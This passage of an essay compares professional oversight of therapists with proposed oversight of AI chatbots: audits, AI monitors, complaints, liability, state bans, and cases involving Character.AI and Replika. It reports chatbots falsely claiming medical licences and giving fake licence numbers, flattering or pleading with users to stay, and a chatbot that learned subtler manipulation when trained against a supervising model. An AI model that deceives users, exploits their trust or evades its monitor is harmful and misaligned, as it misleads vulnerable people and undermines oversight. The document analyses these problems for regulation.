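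But the consultant normally hears only what the therapist chooses to tell, and the therapist can pick a friend who will approve of anything. One therapist who was regularly having sex with a patient told his consultant only about "struggles with countertransference". Psychiatric Times advises therapists to bring up exactly what they feel they must hide. This is good advice for a therapist who is still wavering, but a determined offender will ignore it.

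A supervisor who knows the truth may also do nothing, as happened when the tribal chairwoman warned the supervisor about Jerrie Simmons's counsellor. The case for consultation rests on clinicians' experience, not on a comparison of therapists with and without it.

The Professional Standards Authority's *Improving the handling of sexual misconduct cases in fitness to practise* (September 2026) describes a less formal kind of supervision, in which a colleague who notices something slightly wrong raises it early, perhaps over coffee, before there is anything to report. This may be enough for an exhausted clinician who is drifting into trouble, but a calculating one would probably become more careful.

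In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT more flattering. The company says some expert testers had told it beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Users in small trials liked the new version, however, and OpenAI went ahead.

### What a reviewer of chatbots could read

Chatbots leave a complete written record, which therapy rarely does. A reviewer can read exactly what the chatbot wrote without relying on its account of the conversation. But the company decides which conversations to keep and which to hand over. If it also chooses the auditor, it can limit scrutiny in much the same way as a therapist who consults a friend and talks mostly about patients other than the one being exploited.

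Another AI model could act as a supervisor and read every conversation as it happens, which no human could do. It should preferably come from a different company, because AI judges slightly favour models from their own company. It should also play no part in training, because a chatbot trained to satisfy its supervisor may learn to misbehave in ways the supervisor misses. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter the training data, their booking chatbot found a subtler way to manipulate customers.

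Any review of conversations intrudes on users' privacy. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in about one of every 1,300 Claude conversations. To find 100 such conversations, a reviewer sampling at random would have to read about 130,000, nearly all harmless and many private.

Suppose instead that software screens the conversations first and flags 90% of the serious ones and 1% of the others (both percentages are invented). The reviewer then reads about 1,390 conversations and finds 90 of the 100 serious ones. That is a great improvement, but about 94% of the conversations the reviewer reads are harmless. Users who know that a stranger could read their harmless conversations may confide less, or move to a service that nobody reviews.

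Auditors can learn a lot before reading any private conversations. They can open test accounts and pose as lonely or grieving users, and they can ask the company what it trains its models to do and what its experiments have shown about keeping people in a conversation. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion-style chatbots and how they test for harm. Company records of this kind are more likely than transcripts to reveal a commercial motive, because a transcript can show that a chatbot begged a user to stay but not that anyone at the company knew begging raised revenue.

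If auditors still need real conversations, they could start with ones that users volunteer, then use software to analyze a random sample that the company keeps for a fixed period. Volunteers are not typical users, and deleting everything else would destroy some evidence. But keeping every conversation indefinitely would create a huge store of secrets that thieves could steal or the company could sell in bankruptcy.

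According to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), California legislation signed in September requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them, and submit to an independent audit of their compliance. Such an audit will reveal much more if the auditor chooses which conversations and experiments to examine, because a company with excellent written policies can still have a manipulative chatbot.

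### Complaints and discipline

The Professional Standards Authority oversees ten bodies that regulate health professionals in the UK and social workers in England. Its figures cover doctors, nurses and many others, so they measure how professional discipline works rather than how psychotherapists behave.

Sexual misconduct featured in 9.5% of these regulators' final hearings in 2021/22, 18.1% in 2024/25 and 16.6% in 2025/26. The Professional Standards Authority can't say whether misconduct has become more common. Victims may be more willing to report it, and employers and regulators now take harassment of colleagues more seriously, so a rise in these hearings could be a good sign for patients.

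About 70% of the hearings end in suspension or striking off, which removes the professional from the register. But some panels are too lenient, and the Authority can appeal to a court if a decision does not protect the public. Between April 2023 and March 2026, it brought 26 appeals in cases involving concerns about sexual misconduct. Of the 20 that have concluded, it won 15, lost one and withdrew four, three of them because of new information.

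These results show that a serious case can fail even after somebody has complained and given evidence at a final hearing. In seven of the 15 successful appeals, the panel had made no findings against the professional or imposed no sanction. In another case, a panel decided that a social worker who had sexually harassed his female colleagues had no sexual motive. The results don't mean that panels get three quarters of their decisions wrong, because the Authority appeals only when it sees no other effective way to protect the public.

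Part of the difficulty is how panels judge witnesses. Trauma can leave people with fragmented memories, and repeated questioning can make their accounts less accurate and less confident. Panels may then mistake an inconsistency for a lie. Witnesses told researchers they felt regulators had treated them as "evidence, not a person", and some withdraw before the hearing.

Most victims never reach a hearing. Only 12% of the patients in Pope and Vetter's study had made a formal complaint. Even if every complaint led to a hearing, and 70% of hearings ended in suspension or striking off, only about eight in every 100 victims would see that result. This estimate is only an illustration, because it combines figures for American patients from several decades ago with figures from recent British hearings. It also understates the benefit of complaints, since one successful complaint can protect all of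 an offender's later patients.

The psychologist Christine Courtois, writing for the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies, notes that people often still treat those who report abuse with suspicion or disbelief. The profession was slow to act. The American Psychological Association did not ban sex with clients in its ethics code until 1977, and some early researchers faced threats to their licences after publishing figures on how common it was.

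Therapists now face heavier penalties. Courtois writes that complaints to licensing boards usually end in suspension or loss of the licence, and that some American states also require jail terms and registration as a sex offender. Patients can sue as well, but an appeal court cut Julie Roy's $350,000 award to $25,000. Many insurers later limited or excluded cover for sex with patients, which gives therapists another reason to avoid it but leaves less money for the people they harm. Nobody knows how well these penalties deter offenders. Fewer therapists now admit to sex with patients, but that may partly be because they are afraid to confess.

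### Complaints, incident reports and liability for chatbots

A complete transcript would solve one of the worst problems in these hearings, because a complainant would not have to remember exactly what the chatbot wrote. It would also give the company everything the complainant wrote. Hartogs used Roy's illness to discredit her, and a company's lawyers could search years of confessions for similar material. A tribunal could limit the lawyers to the parts of the record relevant to the complaint.

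Pennsylvania's state government, the Shapiro Administration, announced in 2026 that people can use a form, a hotline or an email address to report chatbots that may be practising a profession without a licence. A 12-member task force reviews the reports.

Relatives need to be able to complain too, because contented users and people with delusions are unlikely to do so themselves. Regulators should also compare complaints about the same model. Similar accounts from two patients strengthen the case against a therapist, and if 50 users reported the same plea from a chatbot, that would be a good reason to test it.

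Incident reporting would make companies disclose problems without waiting for a complaint. Operators of companion chatbots must file annual reports with Rhode Island's attorney general from July 2027, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). California's SB 243 also requires annual reports from that month, including how often a company referred users to crisis services.

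The number of crisis referrals is a poor measure of safety. A company that looks hard for users in danger will report more of them than one that hardly looks, and exploitation need not involve a crisis. Reports would be more useful if they also covered complaints of dependence, unusually heavy spending and product changes that made users stay longer. Regulators would still need to audit the reports, because not every confirmed incident in Flemish psychiatric hospitals reached the government, despite a duty to report them.

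Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm, including harm that legislators did not foresee. SB 243 lets injured users sue. Fines set for individual practitioners, however, may have little effect on a large company. Illinois, for example, can fine anyone who offers unlicensed therapy up to $10,000 per violation, but its law does not define what counts as one violation by a chatbot. If a chatbot had 45,500 unlawful exchanges, the maximum fine would be $10,000 if the state treated them as a single violation and $455 million if it counted each exchange.

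Withdrawing a model is roughly like striking off a therapist. Under a New York law signed in October 2026, penalties for a companion chatbot that behaves unsafely with children can include shutting it down and destroying data. A shutdown could protect far more people than the removal of one therapist, but it would end every relationship on the service, including those that did no harm. The state should make sure that injured users have copies of their conversations before anyone destroys the data. A company might also release much the same model as a new product, whereas a struck-off therapist can't legally rejoin the register under another name.

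### State bans on AI therapy

Seven American states had banned AI therapy chatbots in some form by November 2026 (Ruder, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, 2026). Illinois and Nevada acted in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed in 2026. These bans mostly rely on the states' existing power to license mental health professionals, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

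The laws differ more than the word "ban" suggests. The table draws on the acts themselves for Illinois and Vermont. For Nevada and Tennessee, it draws on *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app maker.

| State | In force since | What the law forbids | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | July 2025 | Implying that an AI is a therapist or doctor, or offering one specifically programmed to provide mental health care | Up to $15,000 per violation |
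| Illinois | August 2025 | Offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Vermont | June 2026 | Offering mental health services, including through AI, unless a professional provides them | Action by the attorney general or injured people under consumer law |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Advertising or presenting an AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 per violation |

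Moen notes that Rhode Island's act copies the structure of the Illinois act almost word for word. It took effect on 22 June 2026, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). Maine treats offering AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice. Colorado's law still allows licensed professionals to use AI for administration. Colorado legislator Gretchen Rydin told DHInsights that patients were mistaking chatbots for legitimate therapy.

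These laws have a sensible purpose. Patients trust a therapist before the first session partly because they believe somebody has checked the therapist's training. A company that calls an untested chatbot a therapist takes advantage of that trust.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids licensed professionals to let AI communicate therapeutically with their clients or detect a client's emotions, but it exempts self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". Oddly, this means that a psychologist who gave a patient Therabot and read every message would break the law, while a companion app that comforted the same patient without supervision might not, as long as it never claimed to offer therapy. The act also has no exception for research, so it could prevent a trial like Therabot's in Illinois.

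The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) avoids some of this. It exempts studies that a research ethics or privacy board has approved. It also lets professionals use AI tools that meet federal health-privacy rules, if they review and approve the services, and recommend software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. This keeps a human professional responsible but still allows chatbots that have been shown to help.

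### The chatbot psychiatrist in Pennsylvania

In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's maker under the law that bars unqualified people from practising medicine. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a department investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had logged about 45,500 interactions with the character by mid-April.

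The investigator told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. She mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could judge if medication would help, she said that was part of her job as a doctor. She claimed that she had studied at Imperial College London and was licensed in Pennsylvania, and gave him a false licence number.

Pennsylvania does not have to prove that Emilie hurt anyone, because its Medical Practice Act allows a court to stop unlicensed practice without evidence of an injury. This is an important advantage over private lawsuits, in which a family has to show that a chatbot caused harm. An investigator can therefore pose as a patient and act before a real patient gets hurt.

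Character.AI has said that disclaimers in every chat tell users to treat what characters write as fiction. This defence is partly persuasive, because an actor who plays a doctor is not practising medicine. But someone who asks a character whether it is licensed in their state may be trying to find out what is real, and a false licence number would then mislead them. No court is known to have ruled on the suit.

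Other companies had the same problem. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a reporter's test of ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. Characters on five sites, including Replika and Nomi, gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked. In some cases the reporter had to write the description that made the character a doctor, so the test shows that these products allowed false licence claims, but not how often users encounter them.

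Companies could quite easily block their AI characters from claiming to hold a licence. That would remove a dangerous lie but do little about exploitation. Hartogs and Herschkopf had real licences, and a character that presents itself as a loving friend can gain a user's trust without claiming one.

### Action against Replika

Regulators have also used laws unrelated to therapy. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million without having to decide whether Replika was a therapist, a friend or a toy. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, lists the reasons as poor age checks, an insufficient legal basis for processing emotional data, and a lack of openness about how the company used the data.

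A few months earlier, three outside organisations had complained to the FTC about Luka, alleging that the company had faked testimonials and used manipulative methods to sell upgrades to vulnerable users. These allegations are closer to exploitation than the Italian findings, but the FTC has not established them. Faked testimonials would be relatively simple to prove. The FTC would probably need Luka's internal records to show that the company took advantage of users' vulnerability.

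Enforcement can hurt users. The Italian authority first acted in February 2023, ordering Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. Mills attributes Replika's removal of romantic features that month to regulatory pressure, and many users grieved over the change. A regulator can reduce this harm by giving the company time to warn people, unless the danger is too urgent to allow a delay.

### Confiding that nobody calls therapy

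The largest gap in the therapy laws is that whether they apply depends mostly on what a company claims or intends, even though people confide in whatever chatbot is available. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a forensic psychiatry journal, cites survey data suggesting that Americans may get more mental health support from ChatGPT than from any other single provider. Yet ChatGPT does not meet the Nevada law's condition of being "specifically programmed" for therapy, and OpenAI does not need to advertise it as a psychologist. The editorial also warns that companies can avoid regulation by describing their products as coaching, support or life advice.

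A company might even make its product less safe to avoid being covered by the law, because asking about symptoms, following a treatment plan and employing psychologists could all make a chatbot look more like a therapist. Federal approval poses a similar problem. According to a New York Times article quoted in the editorial, most companies have to choose between satisfying the FDA and keeping up with competitors who release new chatbots every week.

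Human professions have the same gap. In Britain, anyone can call themselves a psychotherapist or counsellor, because the law does not protect those titles. Landy remained Brian Wilson's business partner after losing his licence.

Laws on companion chatbots cover some conversations where users confide in an AI but therapy laws don't apply. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists 11 states that had passed such laws by the middle of the year. According to Moen, these laws require companies to disclose that users are talking to an AI and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Both requirements are useful, but a company could meet them and still have its chatbot press a lonely user to spend more.

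New York's October law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes further by regulating what a companion chatbot does, whatever its maker calls it. It lists a dozen kinds of unsafe behaviour towards children, including encouraging secrecy, which is one of the clearest warning signs in the therapist cases. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which could make it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from forbidden behaviour. The ban on flattery, for instance, could lead a cautious company to stop its chatbot from praising a child's homework.

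The same approach could protect adults if the list were shorter. Legislators could bar any chatbot that people confide in, including a general assistant, from using their disclosures to sell them things, asking them to keep secrets from their families or making them feel guilty for leaving. These rules would cost a company almost nothing in conversations about cooking or spreadsheets, so it would not have to work out which conversations count as therapy. Legislators could then require clinical trials and professional supervision only for products that claim to treat an illness.
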